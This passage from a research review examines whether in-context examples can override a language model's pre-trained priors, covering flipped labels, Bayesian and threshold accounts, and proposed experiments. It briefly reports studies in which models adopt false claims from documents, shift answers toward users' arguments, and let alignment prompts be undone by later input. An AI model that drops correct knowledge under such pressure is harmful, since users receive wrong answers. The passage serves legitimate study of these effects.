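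With flipped labels, the models followed the new rule better than chance, but they stayed less confident than with ordinary labels, and their confidence seemed to level off before the prompt was full. Telling a model about the flip helped at first but eventually made no difference. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples can't fully overcome what a model learned in pre-training. They warn that a prompt meant to align a model may therefore fail to replace its trained preferences, and that later user input may easily undo the prompt's effect.

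### Evidence against the meaning of a word

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reached a stronger conclusion from much shorter prompts. Eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights had an "override rate" of exactly zero on eight tasks, with up to eight flipped examples. But even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score zero, because the definition counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, which always differ.

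On sentences from film reviews, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the true label 83.4% of the time after two examples with flipped labels, 66.4% after four and 37.4% after eight. There were only two labels, so it followed the flipped rule 62.6% of the time after eight examples, having passed 50% at about six. All eight models were still losing accuracy on this task between four and eight examples, and the experiment stopped at eight.

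The models followed the examples less well when Krishna Kumar rotated three or four labels. On news stories with four possible topics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the true topic 43.9% of the time and the rotated one 20.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. But eight examples include each topic only twice on average, and Bigelow and colleagues needed longer prompts before models followed their rotated sentiment labels. Each of Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify the text in the ordinary way, which is evidence against the new rule.

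Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, directly separated the evidence from the prior. They wrote each prompt twice, once with labels that described the examples correctly, such as "animal" and "food", and once with the two words swapped. They measured the log-odds of the label that fitted the examples against the other label. With ordinary labels, the examples and the meanings of the words support the same label, so the log-odds are R + P, where R is the contribution of the examples and P is the contribution of the meanings. With swapped labels, the meanings support the other label, so the log-odds are R − P. Half the sum of the two measurements is therefore R, and half their difference is P.

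They used 12 examples and base models from the Qwen3 family. The last column divides R equally among the 12 examples to estimate the crossing point:

| Model size | R | P | Log-odds with exchanged labels | Estimated crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 12.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 | 11.0 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 | 10.5 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 | 8.8 |

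As models get larger, their priors get stronger, but their use of the examples improves even faster. The estimated crossing points differ by less than four examples. If the estimates are right, all four models would fail in an experiment with eight examples and succeed in one with 16. If later examples add less than earlier ones, the crossing points would be further apart.

The split into R and P also helps explain the plateau Kossen and colleagues found. Suppose R is 3 and P is 2. The model then gives the expected answer a probability of 99% with ordinary labels and 73% with flipped ones. If R kept growing, both probabilities would approach 100% and the gap would disappear, even if P stayed the same. A lasting gap in confidence therefore suggests that R has stopped growing.

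Another of their experiments suggests why R might stop growing. They switched from ordinary to flipped labels partway through the prompt, or the other way round, and compared the models' predictions after equal numbers of each. The models favoured whichever rule had come last. This kind of forgetting limits how much evidence a long prompt can provide, but the flipped rule could still win if that limit were above P.

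### A hundred rows of a table

The most persistent failure occurs when a model has to reproduce frequencies. In *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026) gave instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B up to 100 records from a table and asked for new records like them. They repeated this 10,000 times with each prompt and compared the results with the original table. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of generated records that would have to change for the frequencies to match.

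With 100 examples, the error was at least 0.21 for all eight categories that had 12 or more possible values. For the month in a bank's marketing records, it was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.58 for Mistral. Copying the frequencies in a random sample of 100 records would give an error of about 0.12 to 0.14 for categories of this size, so the models left much of the information in the prompt unused.

"Lock-in" is too strong a word for most of these results. On a table of credit card transactions, Qwen's average error for categories was 0.61 after 10 examples, 0.48 after 50 and 0.38 after 100, so it was still falling. For jobs, which had 494 possible values, the error fell only from 0.99 to 0.83 between 10 and 100 examples. But because 100 records can't contain all 494 jobs, a generator that used only the jobs in its prompt would have an error of at least 0.25.

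Pelusi and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the pre-trained prior, but they acknowledge other possible causes. The prompt gave summary statistics for the numerical columns, which the models reproduced better, but no frequencies for most categories. Instruction tuning can also make a model's output less varied. If the prior were responsible, the errors should lean towards the frequencies the model produces without examples. Checking for this would be a more specific test than measuring the size of the error.

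Fine-tuning worked much better. After LoRA training on a tenth of each table, Qwen's average error for categories was between 0.03 and 0.07. But the fine-tuned model was trained on between 1,116 and 129,668 records, while the prompt contained only 100. Separating the effect of the method from that of the amount of data would require fine-tuning the model on the same 100 records. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar contrast on a puzzle that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the start. When the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped, models that relied only on examples did very poorly, while fine-tuned ones did significantly better.

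### A passage the model can find but does not use

Models sometimes fail to follow a context they can describe correctly. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on English idioms such as "spilled the beans". The prompt began with a scene, such as a warehouse that stores sacks of beans, followed by up to about 128,000 tokens of irrelevant text and then a sentence containing the idiom. The model had to choose between the idiom's literal and figurative meanings. In separate prompts, the model had to identify the opening scene, or interpret the sentence without any scene.

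When their default reading was wrong, the models identified the scene at least 98.9% of the time. The scene corrected the reading in between 80.6% of these cases (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 100% (Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1). With both questions in a single prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified every scene but still misread 8 to 10% of the idioms. In 19 errors on "cold feet", the models chose the figurative meaning even though they had identified the scene as one about literally cold feet.

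These errors show that finding information and acting on it are separate abilities. They don't show a limit on what context can do, because the prompt contained only one relevant scene and the irrelevant text made it longer without adding evidence. A Bayesian could say that the idiom's usual meaning outweighed one scene. But the human annotators agreed with the intended reading in all 100 of their judgements, so if the models did weigh the evidence, they gave the scene too little weight or the idiom's usual meaning too much.

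Extended reasoning, the text that a model generates for itself before answering, may be a simpler explanation for the differences between models. He and colleagues turned it off in five of the models and left the providers' default settings in place for the other three, which are the three with perfect scores. Reasoning may therefore help a model use what it has found. The researchers list this as a question for later work.

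### A rule that takes hold too easily

Very few examples can also override the prior in small models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models ranked "dog" above "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples had mixed labels. Always giving the same answer is a much simpler rule than working out the usual answer and then swapping it.

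In another test, the labels came from a set of five nonsense words. Four models gave these words a combined probability of 42 to 67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian would find such a mixture uninformative and go back to "dog". This is a poor argument, because eight nonsense answers in a row would be extremely unlikely if the rule were to name the animal, so they are strong evidence that the next answer will also be nonsense.

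The effect of position is harder to explain with the simple Bayesian account. One example with the label "dog" raised accuracy from 0 to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first. Forgetting earlier examples would give the last one more weight, but the forgetting would have to be very strong to produce a difference this large.

### Known skills and new functions

Examples seem to work best when they direct a model to something it can already do. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on edited pictures, such as one of a peacock with three legs. A model relying on its knowledge of birds would answer that the peacock had two. After 16 examples, accuracy on pictures that contradicted the prior rose by 27.2 percentage points for Qwen3-VL with 235 billion weights and by 15.1 for the 32-billion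 version. Accuracy on pictures that agreed with the prior hardly changed, so the models had learned more than the answer format.

The gains were smaller and less selective for the versions with 4 and 8 billion weights. When judging which way an object faced, the 8-billion model became 11.5 points worse on pictures that contradicted the prior, while the largest model improved by 39.8 points. Wang, Wu and colleagues also found that examples helped less when the underlying visual skill was weak. The successful models could already recognize legs and count, so they only had to use the picture instead of the prior.

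Learning new knowledge from a prompt differs from overriding the prior, because the prior may offer no answer. When *CL-bench* (2026) removed the documents that taught new material, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of 1,000 tasks. A model that solves such tasks with the documents is learning from the context, but not necessarily overriding a prior answer.

Some researchers argue that even when a model appears to learn a new function from examples, it is choosing among functions it learned in pre-training. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on a single class of function and then tested them on others. A network that had learned only linear functions did not learn a quadratic one from examples. As the number of examples grew, its error approached that of a linear model fitted to the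 same examples. The quadratic function effectively has a prior of zero for such a network, so more examples only help it find the best linear approximation.

They found a similar limit with labels that had no established meaning. Networks trained on a wide range of labels could use unfamiliar ones, as long as the function connecting inputs to labels belonged to a familiar class. When that function changed from linear to quadratic, more variety in the training labels made no difference. Success with labels like "foo" and "bar" therefore doesn't prove that a model can learn a new kind of rule.

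The evidence from pre-trained models is less direct. In one test, Llama-3-8B had to assign word vectors to ten labels by a random linear rule. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, even with about 1,000 examples, but was much higher when the same inputs recurred and it could copy their labels. In another test, the correct answer was the usual label spelled backwards, so "positive" became "evitisop". The model more often reversed the word in the question, presumably a more familiar task.

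Kossen and colleagues, however, found that Llama-2 could learn to tell which of two researchers had written a private message, even though the messages could not have been in its training data. Whether this counts as a new function depends on the definition, since the model already knew how to recognise people by their style but had not encountered these two writers. If every success counts as selecting an old function, the theory is as hard to refute as a Bayesian account that allows any prior.

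Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, gave the Pythia models sequences of random tokens that were very unlikely to occur in the training text. The models could continue a sequence when it appeared again, so they weren't just recalling training text. But they did so less well when the tokens were rare, which suggests they weren't purely following a rule either.

A procedure that simply copied would work equally well for any token. A Bayesian account also has trouble explaining the weakness with rare tokens, because they are less likely to repeat by accident. If a token makes up one in a million of the training text, its reappearance in the expected place is much stronger evidence of copying than that of a token that makes up one in a hundred. The model probably does worse on rare tokens because it has seldom encountered them and so represents them less well. The weakness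 would then come from how the model processes the evidence, not from a prior against the pattern.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The studies differ in so many ways that their headline results are hard to compare:

| Study | Models | Examples | Instruction tuning | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-3 to PaLM-540B | 16 per label | With and without | Accuracy on original labels | Some large models follow flipped labels |
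| Kossen and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion weights | Up to a full prompt | Mostly without | Accuracy and probabilities | Models learn flipped labels but stay less confident |
| Krishna Kumar | 1 to 12 billion | 1 to 8 | Mostly with | Chosen label | Some models follow flipped labels more often than not |
| Gao and Gao | 0.6 to 8 billion | 12 | Mostly without | Log-odds between labels | Near balance, better in larger models |
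| Pelusi and colleagues | 7 billion | 0 to 100 | With | Frequencies in generated records | Large errors remain for categories with many values |
| He and colleagues | Eight recent models | One scene | Not compared | Choice between two meanings | 81 to 100% of wrong defaults corrected |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | 2 to 235 billion | 0 to 32 | Not compared | Exact answer | Large gains in large models |
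| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Up to about 1,000 | Without | Exact label | Near guessing on a random linear rule |

Researchers have tested the effect of model size most thoroughly, and larger models within a family usually follow flipped labels more readily. But size can't be the whole explanation. After eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 45.5% on Krishna Kumar's five two-label tasks, slightly below chance. The much larger GPT-3 model fell to that level only with 16 examples per label. Some of the tasks differed, but the newer model's better training probably matters too.

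The number of examples probably explains much of the conflict, since several experiments ended while behaviour was still changing. But longer prompts don't guarantee that the examples will override the prior. Liu cites *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as evidence that smaller models struggle to override the meanings of labels even with hundreds of examples. Both could be right if large models make better use of long prompts.

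Instruction tuning has had mixed effects on how readily examples override the prior. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM's accuracy could fall to 31% with flipped labels, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below 50%. Krishna Kumar's results show the same tendency in Llama-3.1-8B, where the tuned version averaged 53.2% on the five two-label tasks and the base version averaged 45.5%. But text-davinci-002, which followed flipped labels so well, was also instruction-tuned. In Gao and Gao's test of Qwen3-4B, tuning made both R and P about 2.5 times as large and barely changed their ratio. The kind of tuning may therefore matter more than whether a model has been tuned at all.

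Researchers have done less to test how the rule itself affects the result. Repeating one label, counting the legs in a picture, swapping two labels and applying a random linear function are very different tasks, and most studies include only one of them. A fair comparison would need to use the same model, prompt lengths and measure for every task. None of the flipped-label experiments covered here used a model released in 2026, so they can't show whether the newest models still follow the usual meanings of words when the examples contradict them.

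## Is there a threshold, and does distance predict it?

A model might keep to the usual labels after eight flipped examples but follow the flipped labels after 16. Those two measurements don't show whether it switched gradually or at a single example, or why it switched by 16 examples rather than 40. UCCT addresses both questions with a threshold that depends on distance.

### A steep curve or a jump

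Examples come in whole numbers, so every learning curve is a series of steps. A true threshold would be an example that moves the log-odds much further than the examples just before and after it. If every example moves the log-odds by about the same amount, there is no threshold, even if the probability rises steeply through 50%.

The choice of prompt lengths can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose the log-odds for a new rule start at −10 and rise by 0.1 with each example. The rule becomes more probable than not after 100 examples, and no single example raises its probability by more than 2.5 percentage points. If a researcher doubled the prompt length each time, the measured probability would be 0.1% at 32 examples, 3% at 64 and 94% at 128. These points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, so the rise looks like a single step. The same axis can also make a jump between short prompts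 look gradual, because it gives the gap between one and two examples as much room as the gap between 64 and 128.

Pass-or-fail scoring has a similar effect. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave nine models sums such as 4 × 28 + 15, along with a suggested answer that was often wrong. The log-odds between the suggested answer and the correct one, measured with and without the suggestion in the prompt, were nearly linearly related. The models' actual answers changed much more abruptly. They gave the suggested answer 78 to 100% of the time when its probability was above 50%, but only 2 to 7% of the time when it was below. Pass-or-fail scoring can also hide a jump. If one example raises a rule's probability from 5 to 45%, the most probable answer stays the same and the score doesn't change.

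Averaging over prompts hides jumps too. In this invented case, five prompts each go from 0 to 100% at a single example, but not at the same one:

| Examples | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D | Prompt E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
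| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every prompt can jump by 100 points when one example is added, while the average never rises by more than 20 points at a time. Averaging the same prompts at every length can't create a jump, because if no prompt changes much when an example is added, the average doesn't either. Researchers can check for hidden jumps by also reporting the spread across prompts. When the average is 50%, the standard deviation is about 50 points if each prompt jumps, but close to zero if the prompts change gradually and together.

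### Abrupt changes on strings of coin flips

In an early report of sudden switching, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) looked at individual sequences instead of averages. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models lists of coin flips that repeated a pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. In one task, the model had to classify the list as coming from a random process or a non-random algorithm. The model text-davinci-003 was highly confident that the list was random until the list reached a certain length, then quickly became just as confident that it wasn't. This happened with nine patterns, at a different length for each.

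In the other task, the model had to continue the list. A later model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, went from producing random-looking flips to repeating the pattern almost every time. The scoring probably exaggerated this change, because a continuation counted only if six flips in a row fitted the pattern. If the chance that each flip fits rises from 80% to 95%, the chance that all six fit rises from 26% to 74%. The judgement task is better evidence of a sharp change, since it needs only a one-word answer.

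Bigelow and colleagues also checked that the models weren't just continuing whatever text came last. They added long runs of alternating flips after multiple-choice questions. On most questions, text-davinci-003 was still likely to return to the question after hundreds of tokens of flips.

They explain the sharp changes as selection among discrete hypotheses. The ideal predictor in Xie and colleagues' theory averages over all the hypotheses, whereas a system that selects would use only the most probable one. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against a repeating pattern. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour, because a random coin would have produced that flip only half the time.

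| Flips seen | Posterior probability of the pattern | Next flip fits the pattern (averaging) | Next flip fits the pattern (selection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 53% | 50% |
| 8 | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 9 | 34% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% | 100% |
| 12 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 14 | 94% | 97% | 100% |

The GPT-3.5 curves are weaker evidence for selection than they look, because averaging can also produce a long plateau followed by a fairly quick rise. In this example, the pattern's posterior probability takes about six flips to rise from 10% to 90%, and a stronger prior lengthens the plateau without slowing the rise. The illustration in the 2023 paper uses prior odds of only 3 to 1, so it has almost no plateau and makes averaging look more gradual than it has to be.

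The observed curves were not perfectly abrupt either, so Bigelow and colleagues also describe a "soft" form of selection. It raises each posterior probability to a power τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For two hypotheses, this amounts to

log-odds used = τ × (prior log-odds + evidence)

This is averaging when τ is 1, and it approaches selection as τ grows. But averaging with a prior and evidence that are both τ times as strong gives exactly the same curve, so the curve alone can't distinguish soft selection from averaging with stronger evidence. Coin flips partly solve this problem, because a flip's evidence for a fixed pattern over a fair coin is known to be ln 2. A rise that took far fewer than six flips would count against averaging over those two hypotheses, though not against averaging over a richer set.

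### One error, one score

Some newer models can change their behaviour after a single piece of evidence. In Zeng and Wang's *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the model learned by trial and error whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words. Then all four correct answers reversed without warning. A model that had learned each word separately would have to relearn all four, but one that recognised the reversal could correct every answer after one mistake.

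In the sessions that Zeng and Wang classified as showing inference, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero at the reversal and recovered to about 80% on the next trial. People recovered to over 90%. In the remaining sessions, accuracy recovered slowly. This contrast is partly a product of the sorting, because Zeng and Wang classified sessions by their accuracy on that same trial. Dividing a continuous range of abilities this way would also give one fast group and one slow group. Bayes' rule also predicts an abrupt recovery here, because one error rules out the old set of answers if only two sets are possible and feedback is always accurate.

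Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found something closer to a threshold when they used language models to grade texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts said the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when told this. On one piece of creative writing, the probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to nearly 100%. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9.

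This pattern didn't hold generally. When GPT-4.1 graded a summary, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, and two larger Llama models hardly responded to the earlier score on the creative-writing text. The prompts also gave an attempt number, which may have caused part of the shift. Still, for the creative-writing text, an earlier score four points from GPT-4.1's own had about the same effect as one only 1.1 points away. A theory in which distance sets the threshold would not predict this.

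### Claims far from the model's own answer

Studies of documents that contradict a model's own answer usually find an effect of distance. *ClashEval* (2024) altered values in documents and found that models accepted an altered value less often the further it was from their own answer. Acceptance also depended on the model. For changes of the same size, Claude Opus followed incorrect documents 30% less than GPT-4o did.

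The same study also found that, in all six sets of questions, models followed the document less when their own answer had been more probable before they received it. For every 10-point increase in that probability, acceptance fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Both results could have the same cause, because the model usually assigns a low probability to values far from its own answer.

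*Task Matters* (2025) reports that models rely more on their own knowledge when a contradictory passage is less plausible. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it should have answered from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible passage contradicted that knowledge. Plausibility also depends on how the passage is written. *Three Regimes* contrasts a 2021 study that swapped names in existing passages, where models kept their own answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 study that used fluent false passages, where models followed the passage 96% of the time.

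Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, varied distance more systematically. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They then reminded each model of its answer and presented an argument for a position on the other side of the scale, between one and six points away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the arguments for persuasiveness and clarity. Adjusting for these ratings and a few other features of the text changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3 to 19%, so the models didn't resist distant positions just because the arguments for them were worse.

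Most models moved readily towards a position two points away, but they put hardly any probability on the exact position when it was four or more points away. Wang and Koch fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and found breakpoints mostly between 2.3 and 3.6 points for older models and between 4.0 and 4.6 for newer ones. They interpret the breakpoint as the distance at which a model stops accommodating a view and starts resisting it.

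A breakpoint of this kind can appear without a threshold. Positions far from a model's answer usually start with a probability close to zero, so it can't fall much further. Any effect that shrinks with distance therefore has to level off near zero, and two lines will then fit better than one. The models' average answers also still moved towards distant positions. They closed 30 to 50% of the gap when it was at most two points, and 7 to 24% when it was at least four. That is a shift of 0.6 to 1 point for a two-point gap and about 0.4 to 1.2 points for a five-point gap, so the models may have moved roughly as far in response to a distant view as to a near one.

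The effect of distance wasn't universal either. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved more towards distant positions than near ones. When Wang and Koch repeated the test on 17 factual questions with four of the models, three showed no significant effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max never moved towards the suggested position.

### Distance inside the model

UCCT needs a distance between internal vectors, not between answers. In the most controlled study of internal geometry, *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues used a model's own vectors to define the task. They recorded the model's vector for each sentence in a large set and found the principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. They then picked one component and labelled each sentence by which side of it the vector fell on. They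 gave the model sentences with these labels and had it label a new one.

The experiments covered eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Accuracy rose quickly with more examples when the labels came from the first, second, fourth or eighth component. It stayed much lower for the 32nd, 128th and 512th, even after hundreds of examples. The sentences were the same in each case, so the difference came from the component that defined the labels.

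Xiong and colleagues tested how well six simple rules reproduced the models' answers. The best one averages the vectors of the examples in each class to make a prototype, then gives a new sentence the label of the nearer prototype. The other five included one that stores every example and one that updates a Bayesian estimate of each class's average. Some of the rules learned the labels more accurately than the language models did from the same vectors, so the vectors contained more usable information than the models extracted.

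The prototype rule may also explain why the later components are so hard to learn. The two prototypes differ mainly along the direction that defines the labels, so the difference is small when the vectors vary little in that direction. Random variation in the other directions can then hide it, and only more examples will average that variation out. For normally distributed vectors, the number of examples needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the variance along the labelled direction. A direction with a tenth of the variance would need about a hundred times as many examples.

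This is another possible reason a model might stay near chance after a long prompt. It may have no strong prior against the rule, but the way it represents the examples may mean they add very little evidence. In the odds formula, the geometry would then affect the strength of each example as well as the starting point.

Xiong and colleagues also report strong correlations between accuracy and the geometry of the final layer, 0.83 for how easily a flat boundary could separate the two classes and −0.87 for the number of directions over which each class spreads. But they measured this geometry after the model had processed the examples, so it reflects learning that has already happened. The rank of the component is a more useful predictor because researchers know it before they write the prompt. However, rank measures how prominent a distinction is, not how far it lies from the model's default,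 and the experiment had no competing rule for the examples to override.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow and colleagues placed six emotions on a map according to Llama-3.1-8B's ratings of stories. Distances on this map had a correlation of 0.92 with distances on a map made from the model's internal states, and 0.93 with distances based on people's ratings of emotion words. The map also helped predict the side effects of steering. For instance, steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings of anger, a nearby emotion, and lowered its ratings of happiness. The correlation between distance and side effect had a magnitude of 0.65 across pairs of emotions and 0.42 across story genres.

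The geometry does predict behaviour here, but it predicts which beliefs change together, not how much text is needed to change one of them. The prediction is also based on few distances, since each group has only six concepts.

Zeng and Wang found that in sessions of their reversal task with fast recovery, the difference between internal states for the two sets of answers tended to lie along the same direction for all four words. This could explain why an error on one word led the model to correct the others. When they trained models with a penalty that encouraged this arrangement in the higher layers, sessions with fast recovery became 2.7 times as common. This is better evidence that the arrangement plays a causal role than a correlation would be, although the training could also have improved the models in other ways. Like the principal components, this arrangement does not measure the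 distance between a default and a new rule.

### Separating distance from prior probability

Distance between answers, distance between vectors and prior probability usually vary together, but they don't always. If a document gives a mountain's height as ten times the true figure, the claim is numerically far from the model's answer, probably has a different internal representation and has a very low prior probability. In arithmetic, a more distant answer can be more probable. The correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, and 137 is further from 127 than 129 is, but a model that tends to make carrying mistakes may assign 137 a higher probability.

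Kawada and Kellis used such cases to vary prior probability on its own. For each sum, they compared the model's most common wrong answer with other wrong answers that were about as far from the correct one and had the same relation to its last digit. All nine models accepted their own usual mistake more often than the matched answers. Gemma-4-31B accepted it 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the matched answers. Among wrong answers the model had never produced, acceptance also rose with prior probability.

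This is good evidence that prior probability matters independently of distance from the correct answer. It doesn't quite separate prior probability from distance from the model's own answer, because the usual mistake was more probable than the correct answer in most cases. For many sums, the suggested mistake was therefore probably what the model would have answered anyway. Its distance from the model's own answer would then be zero, while the matched answers would be farther away.

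Their results also show how strongly the prior counts. The straight line relating the log-odds with and without the suggestion has the form

log-odds with the suggestion = w × log-odds without it + evidence from the suggestion

Bayes' rule requires w to be 1, but it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models. If w is 0.4, an answer that starts 5 units behind needs 2 units of evidence to draw level, and one that starts 10 units behind needs 4. The amount needed rises steadily with the deficit, with no sign of a boundary beyond which the models reject every suggestion. In every model, w was lower when the suggestion came from a tool, such as a calculator, than when it came from a user. An answer with the same prior probability and distance can therefore need different amounts of evidence depending on its source.

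| Study | What the researchers varied | What they held fixed or adjusted for | What could still vary with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClashEval* | Distance between the document's value and the model's answer | The question | Prior probability and vector distance |
| Wang and Koch | Distance between positions on a scale | Quality of the argument | Prior probability and vector distance |
| Xiong and colleagues | The internal direction that defines the labels | The set of sentences | Prior probability of the rule |
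| Kawada and Kellis | Prior probability of a wrong answer | Distance from the correct answer | Distance from the model's own answer, and vector distance |

None of these studies varied the distance between internal vectors while holding both the distance between answers and the prior probability fixed. The closest evidence goes against UCCT. Ortu and colleagues found that GPT-2 kept to the true answer more often when the false one had a similar meaning. Where resistance does increase with distance, prior probability could explain it, and researchers can measure prior probability directly from the model's answers without choosing a layer or a definition of distance.

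## Experiments that could tell the accounts apart

In most experiments so far, a rule that differs greatly from a model's default also starts with a low probability, so the results fit more than one account. Six tests could distinguish the accounts. In each, a new rule, such as swapped labels or a minus sign that means "add", conflicts with one the model learned in training. The main measurement is the log-odds of the new rule's answer relative to the old rule's.

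| Test | Implicit Bayesian inference | Competing strategies | Belief dynamics | Density and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the crossing point | Prior log-odds ÷ evidence per example | No prediction | (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) | exp(d_r − ρ_d), in the version with + log k |
| Reorder the examples | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect on the score |
| Match prior odds, vary distance | No effect if the evidence also matches | No prediction | No prediction | More distant rules need more examples |
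| Switch the rule, then switch back | Only the counts for each rule matter | Only the counts matter | Only the counts matter | The path matters (2025 version) or doesn't (2026 version) |
| Extend the prompt | New rule keeps gaining | New rule levels off | New rule gains ever more slowly | Old rule returns |
| Use a rule absent from training | Model never learns it | Model learns it partly | No prediction | Model never learns it |

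The column for competing strategies follows Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, in which training fixes the weight of each strategy.

### Forecasting the switch

The log-odds without any examples measure the prior, but forecasting the crossing point also requires the strength of the examples. Bigelow and colleagues fitted both the prior and this strength to the model's behaviour, although they could have measured the prior directly from their prompts without examples.

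Swapped labels allow a forecast with no fitted constants. Gao and Gao split the log-odds into evidence R and prior P, which give R + P with ordinary labels and R − P with swapped ones. If P is the log-odds of the usual label in a prompt without examples, then

log-odds for the swapped rule = log-odds with N ordinary examples − 2P

A researcher can run only prompts with ordinary labels and use the results to forecast the whole curve for swapped labels. Suppose the log-odds of the usual label are 2 with no examples, 3 after four ordinary examples and 4 after 16. If swapped examples shift the log-odds by the same amounts in the opposite direction, the log-odds of the swapped label should be −2, −1 and 0, so the switch should come at 16 examples.

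The forecast assumes that evidence adds to the prior and that a swapped example is as informative as an ordinary one. If the switch consistently came later than forecast across tasks, that would count against both the belief dynamics model and the simple Bayesian account.

Other rules, such as the redefined minus sign, have no ordinary version to measure, so researchers would have to extrapolate the switch point from short prompts. In the belief dynamics formula, log-odds of −4, −3 and −2 after zero, one and four examples imply a switch at 16 examples. If the last measurement is off by 0.1, the predicted switch moves to 13 or 20, depending on the direction of the error. Researchers should therefore forecast a range and test how often the true switch point falls inside it.

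The prior can be hard to measure, because a model given no examples may not answer in the right format. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) therefore starts its learning curves at one example. One remedy is to use the same instruction at every prompt length, listing the permitted answers without favouring either rule. Answers that fit neither rule also need their own category. Krishna Kumar left them out, so the set of questions behind a score could change with the number of examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues used the same ten sets of examples for every question at a given prompt length and balanced the labels where possible, so a change in how often each label appeared couldn't explain the gains.

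Experiments can test the threshold account only if researchers calculate the score before recording the model's answers. The published densities and distances failed to reproduce the crossing points for the number bases, so the account would first need a better measure of distance. The competition account makes no prediction for a large language model, because nobody can write down what the memorizing and generalizing strategies would each predict.

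### Reordering the examples

If the prior log-odds of a new rule are −3 and each example adds or subtracts 0.5, then a prompt with ten examples that support the rule and four that oppose it gives log-odds of −3 + 5 − 2 = 0. The rule's probability is then 50%, whatever the order of the examples.

Now suppose that each new example multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9. If the four opposing examples come last, their weights add up to 3.44 and those of the ten supporting examples to 4.27. The log-odds are −3 + 0.5 × (4.27 − 3.44), or −2.58. If the opposing examples come first, their total weight is only 1.20 and that of the supporting examples is 6.51, which gives −0.34. In Zhang and colleagues' version of forgetting, the prior fades as well:

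| | Opposing examples last | Opposing examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% |
| Older examples fade | 7% | 42% |
| Older examples and the prior fade | 43% | 88% |

The probabilities in the last two rows are very different, but in both rows the gap between the two orders is 2.24 units of log-odds. The gap therefore measures how fast examples fade, even if we don't know the prior or whether it fades too. If examples counted for less because they came late in the prompt, the gap would have the opposite sign.

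The same prompts can also separate the belief dynamics model from simple addition. For prompts with mixed evidence, the derivation in Bigelow and colleagues' appendix gives

evidence = γ × (supporting examples − opposing examples) / N^α

where N is the total number of examples. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, six supporting examples provide 2.45 units of evidence, but ten supporting and four opposing provide only 1.60. With equally strong independent examples, the two prompts would provide the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues' own examples all supported one rule, so their data can't settle this.

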